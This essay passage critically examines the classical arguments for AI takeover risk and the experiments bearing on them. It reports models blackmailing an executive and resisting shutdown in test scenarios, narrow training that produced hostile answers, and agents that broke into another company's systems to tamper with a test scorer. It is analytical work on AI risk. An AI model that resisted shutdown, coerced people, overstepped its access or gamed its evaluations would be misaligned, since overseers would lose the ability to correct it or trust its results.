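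That warning applies to some of the arguments from MIRI. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares listed over a dozen things that must go right and put the chance of ruin above 90%. He conceded that these things are correlated, since a civilization competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. Nobody can therefore get his figure by multiplying their separate probabilities. His estimate depends largely on a judgment that humanity is not competent. A commenter pointed out that he also assumed, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat us.

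MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for AI to quickly outperform people at science and engineering. This claim is less fragile than one that requires all of the advantages, but it still needs evidence that at least one would be enough.

### Grace's three steps

Grace's 2022 reconstruction is shorter than Carlsmith's and sets no deadline. It assumes that people build superhuman AI and then makes three claims. The first is that any such system is likely to be goal-directed. The second is that, if it is, the outcomes it aims for will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. The third is that if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

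She wrote it to show where the gaps were. In the first step, "goal-directed" can mean that a system relentlessly maximizes something, or just that describing it as having aims is useful. There are economic reasons to build the weaker kind of system, but the danger in the classical story comes from the stronger kind. The argument needs a single meaning of "goal-directed" under which both the incentive and the danger are plausible.

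One of her objections to the second step is that small differences in values may not be disastrous. She also noted that a system might care only about the near future, in which case it would gain little from a long campaign to take over the world.

Grace thought the third step assumed too much about intelligence. Humans dominate other animals largely because they share knowledge and cooperate, so a clever machine doesn't automatically have humanity's advantages. It would also face people who use other AI systems as tools. The basic argument doesn't quantify how much new thinking AI adds, how quickly it does so, or who controls it.

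She added that the whole argument may prove too much. Corporations can do things no individual can, and they pursue goals that don't exactly match human values, so the same reasoning seems to imply that they should already have ruined the world. A defender can reply that corporations are made of people, who limit what the corporations do and how far they can outthink everyone else. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on how large AI's advantage will be, which was one of the gaps on her list. Grace concluded that it was reasonable to worry about AI, but she didn't see how anyone could be nearly certain of disaster.

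### From thought experiments to training

Grace's list shows how much depends on the goals that training produces. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann described how a system trained roughly like today's best models could become dangerous, without assuming that its goal was picked at random.

In their account, developers train a network on a lot of data, then reward it for behavior that people rate highly. As it becomes more capable, it may learn how its training works and what its raters fail to notice, and use this to get rewards it doesn't deserve. It may also develop goals of its own that apply well beyond its training tasks. If raters consistently reward the wrong behavior, or if the right behavior always occurs alongside something else, those goals may not be the ones developers intended. A system with broad enough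 goals would then have reasons to seek power and to behave well while people are watching.

Bales and colleagues illustrate the two ways of getting the wrong goal with much simpler systems. In the first example, the reward itself was wrong. A program was supposed to win a boat race in a video game, but its designers rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles collecting them forever. In the second, a program learned to gather apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields to protect itself. It kept collecting shields in places with no monsters, where they were a waste of effort.

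Both examples show that training can produce behavior nobody intended, but not that it will produce goals broad enough to make a system seek control over people. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann rely most on extrapolation for this second claim. They keep instrumental convergence, but apply it only after giving reasons to expect a particular kind of goal. This is a real improvement on the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is assumed without explanation.

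*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also adds a premise that Carlsmith's list doesn't state separately, which is that some systems know that they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. A system that can't tell training from use would find it hard to behave well only during training.

### Two academic versions

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung defended a bolder conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His argument has four main premises: it will be possible to build AI that can disempower humanity; if it is possible, people will build it; some of these AIs will be misaligned; and the misaligned ones will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals.

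Unlike Carlsmith, Dung has no separate step in which a costly disaster gives people a chance to respond. His last premise also has to establish a lot. Thorstad reports that Dung counts a system as misaligned if its goals don't match those its designers want it to have. Under that definition, it is fairly easy to show that some misaligned AI will exist, since even an AI that slightly overvalues green tea would count. Dung still has to show that some of the powerful systems will be misaligned badly enough to try to disempower everyone.

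Bales and colleagues were more cautious. They organized the case around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy them. They kept the intelligence explosion, which Carlsmith had played down, but treated it as a separate argument, on which such an explosion could make power-seeking more dangerous.

For that argument they used a version by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After ten rounds, the latest machine is about 2.6 times as intelligent as the original designers. But if each improvement is only half the size of the one before, intelligence levels off at about 21% above the original designers' level. Chalmers's argument needs something like the first pattern to hold for long enough.

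These percentages may not mean anything. Bales and colleagues point out that we may be able to tell which of two systems is more intelligent without being able to say that it is 10% more intelligent. If so, nobody can state the premise that each increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate further increase. They found neither the defenders nor the critics of an intelligence explosion fully convincing, and they regarded the questions about power-seeking as unsettled too.

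### The 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Instead of multiplying probabilities, they argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path to them isn't. Their example is an ice cube in hot water, which we know will melt even though we don't know where each molecule will go.

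The book keeps most of the classical case and updates its account of where goals come from. Developers train modern AI instead of writing it line by line, so they don't choose the goals it ends up with. The main analogy is with human evolution, as in the older argument, but the example is people's taste for artificial sweeteners rather than contraception. Many chapters open with a parable, and a long story in the middle follows an imaginary AI called Sable as it escapes its developers and eventually wipes out humanity.

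These devices make the argument easy to follow, but they can't support so much confidence alone. The philosopher William MacAskill found the book's argument weak and objected that it moves too easily from imperfect alignment to an AI that wants to take over. He also thought the evolutionary analogy was limited because developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in many situations and change its training when they don't like the results.

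Yudkowsky and Soares do answer the point about imperfect alignment in their book. They argue that an AI with many strange preferences would almost always find something it liked better than a world full of happy, free people. This is the fragility of value argument again, and it works if the AI is free to rearrange everything to suit itself and its preferences have little to do with ours. MacAskill was questioning whether training would produce an AI like that.

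Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that it depends on a sudden leap in capability but barely defends that assumption. Garfinkel had made a similar complaint about the older arguments. Yudkowsky replied to such objections that a gradual path doesn't remove the problem. He argued that at some point people go from failures they can learn from to a failure that kills them, and whatever they learned before that point has to keep working after it.

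That is a good reason not to treat slow progress as a guarantee of safety. But how much people can apply from earlier systems depends on how different the last safe system is from the first dangerous one, and the reply doesn't establish that. Carlsmith had made much the same point to Soares in 2021. He expected developers to release systems in limited ways, watch what went wrong and pull them back, and he thought it was misleading to picture someone pressing a big red button with almost no data about what would happen.

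## What trained AI systems show about the arguments

Carlsmith expected people to learn from watching early systems go wrong, and since 2025 they have seen many examples. Language models have blackmailed executives in tests and sabotaged attempts to switch them off. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems.

Omohundro and Bostrom predicted roughly this kind of behavior, reasoning that staying on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. A language model might do the same things for a different reason, such as having learned from many stories about machines that fight to survive. A result can therefore match the conclusion of a classical argument without showing whether the argument is right.

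### Consistent answers

According to the coherence argument, very capable systems will look like expected-utility maximizers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to pick the first.

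They then looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Fewer than 1% of these sets were circular in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random answers, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. A utility function with random noise fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

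Mazeika and colleagues' results are good evidence that large models' stated preferences have some order, but weaker evidence that those preferences are complete. The study treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't answer that it has no preference. Thornley's test, which slightly improves one option, would be more informative.

The study also doesn't test the reason the coherence argument gives for consistency, which is that an agent with circular preferences can be made to lose money. The models faced no such loss. The researchers suspect that overlapping training text explains why larger models' preferences also become more alike, and it might explain the consistency too. A model that has learned how people usually rank outcomes can give consistent answers without ever having lost money through inconsistent ones.

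If more capable models tend to have similar preferences, then intelligence and values are not independent among the systems people have built so far. This does not affect the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, because someone could train an equally capable model on different data and give it different values.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny having any such preference if asked directly. That is a problem for Barnett's argument, which relied on the model's answers to direct questions. More reassuringly, larger models were more strongly opposed to AIs gaining power by coercion. But they were also less willing to have their values changed, as one would expect from the argument for goal preservation. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show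 that current models actively resist such changes.

### Inconsistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, got what looks like the opposite result. They wanted to know whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. To measure this, they split a model's error into two parts:

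error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

Suppose a darts player's throws land on average 3 cm to the left of the target, with a variance of 1. The mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, and the incoherence, which is the share of that error due to variance, is 10%. After some practice, the throws land on average only 1 cm to the left, with the same variance, so the error is 2 and the incoherence is 50%. The player's "incoherence" has risen even though the darts are no more scattered.

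Hägele and colleagues ran most questions at least 30 times on several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

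The effect of model size was less clear. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, but the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. If so, the classical arguments describe the less likely danger. But the experiments mostly leave that danger out. The researchers believe the training objective in their tasks was close to what people intended, and they worry that where it isn't, bias would come to dominate as models improve. The paperclip maximizer has the wrong objective, so these results are weak evidence against that scenario.

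The two studies are compatible, because a model can have consistent preferences and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a task. *Utility Engineering* is about preferences that a model expresses in a single letter, while *The Hot Mess of AI* is mostly about the results of long tasks. A more direct test of the coherence argument would be to offer a model trades that leave it worse off, train it on tasks where such trades reduce its reward, and see whether it stops accepting them.

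### Narrow training, broad change

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The model then gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class.

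Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, since the same model does worse on some questions than on others. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how well it would do on a question afterwards, so the result seems to depend a good deal on what the model had already learned.

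The experiment gives the classical arguments some support. Developers who change one narrow habit may also cause a much larger change they didn't want, which makes it harder to be confident that a model has the intended values. The experiment also shows that a little extra training can give a capable model much worse values, as the buildability version of orthogonality would lead us to expect.

But the result fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of a mind that lacks only boredom. In Betley's experiment, many attitudes changed together. If values are linked in this way, training may have difficulty removing just one, and the effects of training in good behavior may also extend beyond the examples used. The hostile model also resembled a familiar kind of villain, although many stranger personalities could have written the same insecure code. This weakens the case for predicting an AI's goals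 by counting the possibilities.

None of this tests the fragility of value itself, because no experiment on a chatbot can measure how much an optimized future would be worth.

### Blackmail

The best-known experiment on instrumental convergence is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It gave models from several companies a harmless business goal and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

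VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% among leading models, while Fortune (2025) put the lowest rate at 79%. In a more extreme version of the test, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die. Anthropic itself called that setup "extremely contrived".

A writer for Lawfare argued that the threat of replacement best explains the blackmail, whether or not the models have real intentions. GPT-4.5, for example, described the threat to its existence in its private reasoning and then decided to use the executive's personal situation against him. This is close to the reasoning Bostrom described.

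Another version of the experiment fits his thesis less well. The researchers gave the models no goal and told them that the replacement would have the same priorities as they did. Most still resorted to blackmail. This is probably weaker evidence for the classical arguments, because an agent that cares only about its aims should welcome a replacement that will pursue them more effectively. Some models said that they didn't trust the description of the replacement, which would give them an instrumental reason to resist. Others just asserted that self-preservation was critical, possibly because they were imitating human attitudes or fiction.

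There is some evidence that models imitate behavior in their training data. According to the website Circlo, Anthropic attributed its models' blackmail in tests to internet text that portrays AI as malevolent, and found that models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmailed anyone in those tests. Fortune (2026) described research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might have picked up a human reluctance to let others come to harm. Such behavior may be dangerous, but Bostrom's argument for self-preservation doesn't explain why a model would protect another model.

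### Apes and actors

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that research of this kind was repeating the mistakes of an earlier field. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists tried to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Another chimpanzee, Nim, was trained in a project led by the psychologist Herbert Terrace, and his longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace later reviewed recordings of Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the chimpanzee.

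Summerfield and colleagues criticized studies of AI "scheming" for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in language that implies human motives. In one widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

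They applied the complaint about theory to experiments that give a model two conflicting instructions. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better, nobody is alarmed when it wavers between them. If the instructions are to finish a task and to shut down, people treat the same wavering as evidence that AI is trying to survive.

The scenario in the blackmail study ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, according to the study's own supplementary material. Summerfield and colleagues compared the model to an actor whose performance as a gangster is little evidence of what he does at home.

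These are good reasons not to treat a 96% blackmail rate as an estimate of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. The comparison with an actor is less reassuring about safety, because an agent with access to a real email account can do harm while playing a part. But the comparison does weaken the study as evidence for instrumental convergence, which is about what agents do to achieve their goals, not the roles they can play.

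### Shutting down in the middle of a test

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, ran the most detailed experiments on shutdown, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of math problems and to fetch each new one with a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

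Thorstad reports that the three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them in advance to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's: they counted anything other than immediately complying with the shutdown as a failure.

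| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

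The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning often included the thought that the warning might be part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did, although they couldn't rule out a mild preference for staying on. They didn't claim their wording would work everywhere.

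The DeepMind study is a strong argument against the view that the models wanted to live, but Bostrom's thesis never required such a desire. If a system resists shutdown because it would interrupt a task, and stops resisting once the task is done, then staying on is an instrumental goal for it. One critic of the study made this point and expected this instrumental reasoning to strengthen as developers train models on longer tasks.

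One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a goal someone assigns for a single session is much less worrying than one the model has in every session. The researcher argued that if people can add the instruction "always let us turn you off" and the model obeys, they have a way to control the worst instrumental goals. The critic replied that a model could work out in every session that power is useful, whatever its goal was.

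Both seem to be partly right. The experiments support the claim that capable models will sometimes treat staying on as a means to an assigned goal. They also show that, in this setting, a clear instruction can outweigh that reason for staying on, which Omohundro's definition of a drive allowed for.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Nobody designed a scenario to elicit the break-in of July 2026, so one of the complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp* does not apply to it. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

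METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the main independent account of the agents' motives, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they were looking for a way to get a passing score without a real solution.

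Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported in a summary published under the same title that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Other reasons included getting solutions to particular tasks, and getting passwords or computing resources that the group could share. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

This is better evidence for instrumental convergence than the blackmail study. The agents had an ordinary goal, passing a test, and they sought information and access that nobody had given them because it would help them pass. In Omohundro's thought experiment, a chess-playing robot breaks into other machines for much the same reason.

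The agents' behavior fits the theory less well when it comes to their own survival. Some risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, to get information for the other agents. An agent whose only goal is to pass its own test has no obvious reason to do this. Omohundro and Bostrom never claimed that an agent would preserve itself when ending its run served its goal better, but it is hard to tell what goal these agents had.

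METR's investigation was limited because it had to delegate much of its transcript analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. Its conclusions about motive also rely on what the agents under investigation wrote while reasoning, which may not accurately reflect what caused their behavior.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Thorstad's paper, which came out shortly before the break-in, sets out how someone might argue from experiments to catastrophe:

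1. Some current AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some future systems probably will too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some will probably do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

He didn't expect critics to dispute the first two claims. He thought Palisade's results gave little support to the third, because they came from a single study of a single task, the models weren't doing anything harmful, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions could remove it.

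The break-in weakens the first of these objections as a general defense of AI systems, because the agents did attack a real company. But they weren't resisting shutdown or trying to gain power over people. Their behavior is evidence for what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, but much weaker evidence that agents would go as far as disempowering humanity.

Events have therefore not vindicated the classical arguments as a whole. Garfinkel accepted instrumental convergence but did not think it implied a high level of risk, and smaller failures have appeared early, roughly as he expected. But the idea that a system with a mundane goal might break into other people's computers can no longer be dismissed as speculation.

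People who studied the break-in disagree about how close it is to an AI takeover. One investigator felt it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. She pointed out that the agents had worked hard to fool an automated scorer and could easily have tried to fool people instead. A reader suggested a simpler description, that the systems were trying very hard to complete a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. That description isn't necessarily more reassuring, because it is close to what Bostrom meant by instrumental convergence.

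## Is informal argument good enough for a young field?

Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no experiments like these to appeal to. They argued mostly in words, and people changed careers and gave money because of what they wrote. Defenders think this was reasonable, but for quite different reasons, some of which justify much less than others.

### Philosophy before mathematics

One defense of informal argument is that researchers have to get clear about an idea before they can state it mathematically. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, argued this in MIRI's 2013 *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. His example is causation, where philosophers wondered for centuries how we could learn what causes what, and some thought we could do so only through experiments, or not at all. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that we can sometimes infer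 causes from observations alone. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, a sprinkler runs on half of all days whatever the weather, and either one makes the lawn wet. Over all days, knowing whether the sprinkler ran doesn't help you guess whether it rained. But if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler didn't run, it must have rained. When two things are unrelated over all days but related on days when the lawn is wet, that is evidence that they both cause the wetness. The mathematics extends this reasoning to problems with far too many variables to work through by intuition.

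Muehlhauser thought each part of the problem of building a friendly AI was somewhere on the same path from philosophy to engineering. But he admitted that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, because they tend to leave something out. His example was Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that considers every computer program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers had claimed it completely solved the problem of learning from experience, but it doesn't, for fairly subtle reasons. Turner's theorems later had a similar problem, by his own account, because they treated reward as an agent's goal.

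The history of causation shows that a subject can become a science after a long informal stage, but not that the conclusions people reach during that stage are right. People's informal conclusions about causation contradicted each other. Muehlhauser was also defending research into how to build safe AI, which doesn't require confidence that unsafe AI would be a catastrophe. His defense excuses starting with informal work, but not claiming "very high probability" at that stage, as Yudkowsky did in *Value is Fragile*.

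A related defense is that early ideas can be useful even if they are wrong. In an online discussion of how the arguments had changed, one commenter noted that people used to reason that advanced AI of any kind would at least maximize a utility function. Many had since rejected that assumption or decided that it implied very little. Another commenter replied that people might have needed to work with utility functions before they could see what was wrong with them. That is plausible, and a good reason not to mock the early work, but leading to better claims doesn't make the early ones true.

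### Rockets without calculus

Yudkowsky made a similar case in a 2018 dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem". He imagines a world where people have learned to build planes and simple rockets by trial and error but haven't discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who wants to work out how to aim a rocket at the Moon, is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth over and over. She has to explain to Alfonso, who keeps talking about "spaceplanes", why anyone should care about cannonballs.

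An earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, uses the same comparison to answer a common question about which specific failure this kind of research would prevent. It likens the question to asking what exactly would go wrong with a rocket if nobody developed calculus, and whether the pilot would be unable to add up tiny vectors fast enough to correct the course. The essay answers that the research isn't a response to one foreseeable accident. For example, researchers study how to reason about unproved mathematical facts because the standard theories of rational agents assume that an agent already knows all such facts, and no real machine does.

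The rocket story is persuasive largely because we know, as Beth does not, that Newton's laws exist and that she is on the right track. Nobody knew that MIRI's research was on the right track. Yudkowsky and Soares came to think that their own alignment research had failed, and they saw no promising new direction. This could mean that the problem is very hard, as they believe, but it also makes the prospect of a better theory a weaker defense of the existing arguments.

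Some readers noticed a gap in the comparison, which is that rocket engineers can usually launch, miss and try again, so they can learn a lot without having a theory first. Beth's work is urgent only if the first serious failure would leave no chance to try again, which the classical arguments are supposed to establish. The comparison therefore can't defend those arguments, though it can help explain MIRI's research to someone who already accepts them.

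### A map of a distant planet

Another defense is that the classical arguments serve a smaller purpose, which is to remove a confusion. In the comments on Ngo's 2021 post about training and deployment, one reader asked people to consider the farthest Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. We know almost nothing about its surface, but we can be very confident that it doesn't match a map of Earth, because that map is one of an enormous number of possibilities. The reader accepted that nature doesn't pick planets at random, and that the one example we have does look like Earth, but thought these facts hardly mattered.

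On this view, people used to be confused about minds, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom became less confused by thinking about the range of possible minds and goals, so anyone who claims that AI will be fine by default should have the burden of proof. The reader welcomed more rigorous work but expected it to confirm what people already knew, much as geologists who understand how continents drift might calculate how rarely a planet ends up looking like ours.

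Some people really were confused about this. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that opinion pieces often assumed a smart enough machine would know better. More recently, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told *El País* in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". She may have meant only that such a system is unlikely. But informal argument is good enough to answer someone who thinks it is impossible, because a coherent description of an intelligent agent with alien goals is a good answer and a theorem wouldn't add much.

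The claim about the burden of proof is much harder to defend. Ngo replied that nobody understands goals well enough to say that almost all of them lead to disaster. He thought the argument was circular, because it assumed that goals are unbounded and concerned with outcomes by default, and then concluded that other goals are hard to get. The coherence theorems might have justified that assumption, but nobody had answered the theorems' critics. The reader didn't think the argument was circular but admitted there was a good chance Ngo was right.

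The planet example also depends on which feature of the planet we ask about. Only a tiny share of possible shapes are nearly round, but we can be confident that the distant planet is nearly round because gravity pulls any planet of that size into a ball. We can't predict its coastlines, if it has any, because they depend on countless accidents. To know whether an AI's friendliness is more like the planet's shape or its coastlines, we have to know what training does. Until we do, a failure to show that AI will be fine doesn't show that it won't be.

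### Deep theories and advance predictions

Yudkowsky offered a further defense in a long written debate with Ngo in 2021. He held that someone can understand a deep theory, such as expected utility theory, before it yields neat predictions about particular machines. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance, because a good record of predictions is one of the main reasons to trust a theory in unfamiliar cases.

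Some theories do work the way Yudkowsky had in mind. An engineer who knows that energy is conserved can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part or predicting how the wheels will turn. If expected utility theory is like this, someone who understands it might be able to reject a plan for safe AI without knowing the details. But physicists trust conservation of energy because it has survived a huge number of precise tests, and Ngo was asking for comparable evidence.

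Yudkowsky thought understanding utility as he did might take practice. He suggested exercises in which you look at an agent whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility, and work out how to pump money out of it or offer it money it would turn down.

These exercises can teach a real skill, but they can also mislead a student about whether the theory is true. They have no solution for an agent with incomplete preferences that follows Petersen's rule. A student who practiced only on agents with complete preferences might solve dozens of exercises and wrongly conclude that the method always works.

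This defense can explain why Yudkowsky was so confident without a derivation he could show people, but it doesn't give anyone else much reason to share his confidence.

### Acting before the argument is finished

Many people think the high stakes justify acting on an incomplete argument. The AI researcher David Krueger liked Garfinkel's 2018 talk, but in *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* he disagreed with what he saw as a general case against trying to influence the far future. He thought the size of our possible impact mostly makes up for our uncertainty about whether it will be good or bad, so it is often worth making guesses and acting on them.

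Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of some precaution. The precaution is worth taking if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, so we don't have to show catastrophe is likely. But we need a reason to think the precaution helps. If it is equally likely to raise or lower the probability by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however bad the catastrophe would be. Warning governments about powerful AI, for example, could lead them to regulate it or to race to build it first.

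Garfinkel agreed that people should take any claim of existential risk extremely seriously and put a lot of resources into finding out whether this one is real. But he didn't want them to treat it as settled, or to commit too much before working out the structure of the arguments. He pointed out that we would be quite worried if the case for climate change depended on a couple of blog posts, or on one book that many people had moved away from.

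On public policy, Thorstad similarly thinks that the scale of concern about existential risks from AI requires a correspondingly strong argument. The UK held an international summit on these risks in 2023, California's legislature passed a bill aimed largely at them, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on them, received over $600 million.

Informal argument seems good enough for a young field, as long as the standard of rigor depends on what people want to do based on the argument. Testing powerful systems before release is fairly cheap and makes sense for several reasons, including the risk of misuse. A permanent ban on advanced AI would need a much stronger argument. High stakes can justify doing research and taking modest precautions based on an unfinished argument, but they don't make its premises more likely to be true.

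### Arguments nobody has written out

The people who thought Garfinkel was too quick to discount unwritten arguments wanted him to give such arguments a lot of weight until someone showed they were wrong. His policy of discounting them looks more reasonable given what he told Lempel and colleagues about how people in the community handled their doubts.

Readers who noticed a missing step often assumed they didn't know enough or that someone had already dealt with it in a private document. Others took the arguments' wide support to mean that experts had checked them. Lempel compared this to an information cascade, in which people rely on each other's apparent confidence and add little evidence of their own.

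Published arguments didn't always get much scrutiny either. Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" gave an account of AI risk that differed from the classical one. Hanson took it to be a version of the principal-agent problem, which arises when you hire someone, such as a mechanic, whose interests differ from yours and whose work you can't fully check. He objected that nothing in the economics literature suggests the problem gets worse when the agent is smarter. Christiano disputed this, and the discussion then fizzled out. Garfinkel thought that if Christiano's account was going to be a main reason for treating AI as an existential risk, someone should go through that literature properly.

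A more serious charge is that loose argument hid errors for years. Thornley's complaint about the coherence theorems is probably the best example, though the main problem there was that people relied on the authority of mathematics without checking the theorems' exact statements, rather than that the language was vague. On the other hand, Garfinkel used an example about airplane windows, as informal as anything in *Superintelligence*, to identify a real mistake in an inference.

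Stating an argument's premises clearly enough for critics to attack them matters more than whether the argument is in words or symbols. The field's youth is a good excuse for not having a theorem about the fragility of value. It explains but doesn't excuse Yudkowsky's leaving the support for that claim spread over most of his blog, where few critics could be sure they had found all of it.

### Too much mathematics

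AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, has almost the opposite complaint. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, its position paper, call the use of mathematical language in moral and political arguments "a mere pretense of theoretical rigor". (She is not the Müller who wrote about orthogonality with Cannon.)

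They mainly criticize longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Suppose 10^16 people could live in the future, and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The expected benefit is 10 million lives. If someone made up the one-in-a-billion figure and the true one is a thousand times smaller, the expected benefit is still 10,000 lives. With numbers this large, a project can look better than almost anything we could do for people alive today, even if the estimate behind it is very poor.

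Müller and Spielkamp also object that probabilities for advanced AI come from experts' personal judgments, whereas expected utility theory ideally uses frequencies from repeated trials, like coin flips. This objection goes too far, because we often have to make decisions about one-time events, and Savage's version of the theory doesn't need frequencies.

Müller and Spielkamp make a better point about which risks people try to calculate. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against threats to their survival. They find this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilization as misaligned AI, but think it gets much less attention because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is.

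This counts against using high stakes to make up for a weak argument, but not against orthogonality or instrumental convergence, since neither thesis depends on multiplying probabilities by future lives. People in the field can also commit both faults at once by arguing loosely for a probability and then doing exact arithmetic with it. Carlsmith partly avoided this by giving a very wide range as well as a single estimate.

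### The same standard for critics

In his response to Garfinkel's talk, Krueger also complained that "We have no good critics." He didn't know of anyone who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously trying to. Machine learning researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng thought the arguments were so obviously wrong that they did little more than say so.

One reader asked when a lack of good critics becomes evidence that a position is right. Another answered that it depends on how many people have examined the position. A lack of critics is strong evidence that 2 + 2 = 4, because one of the many people who use that fact would have noticed a problem, but it is much weaker evidence for a claim that few people know or care about.

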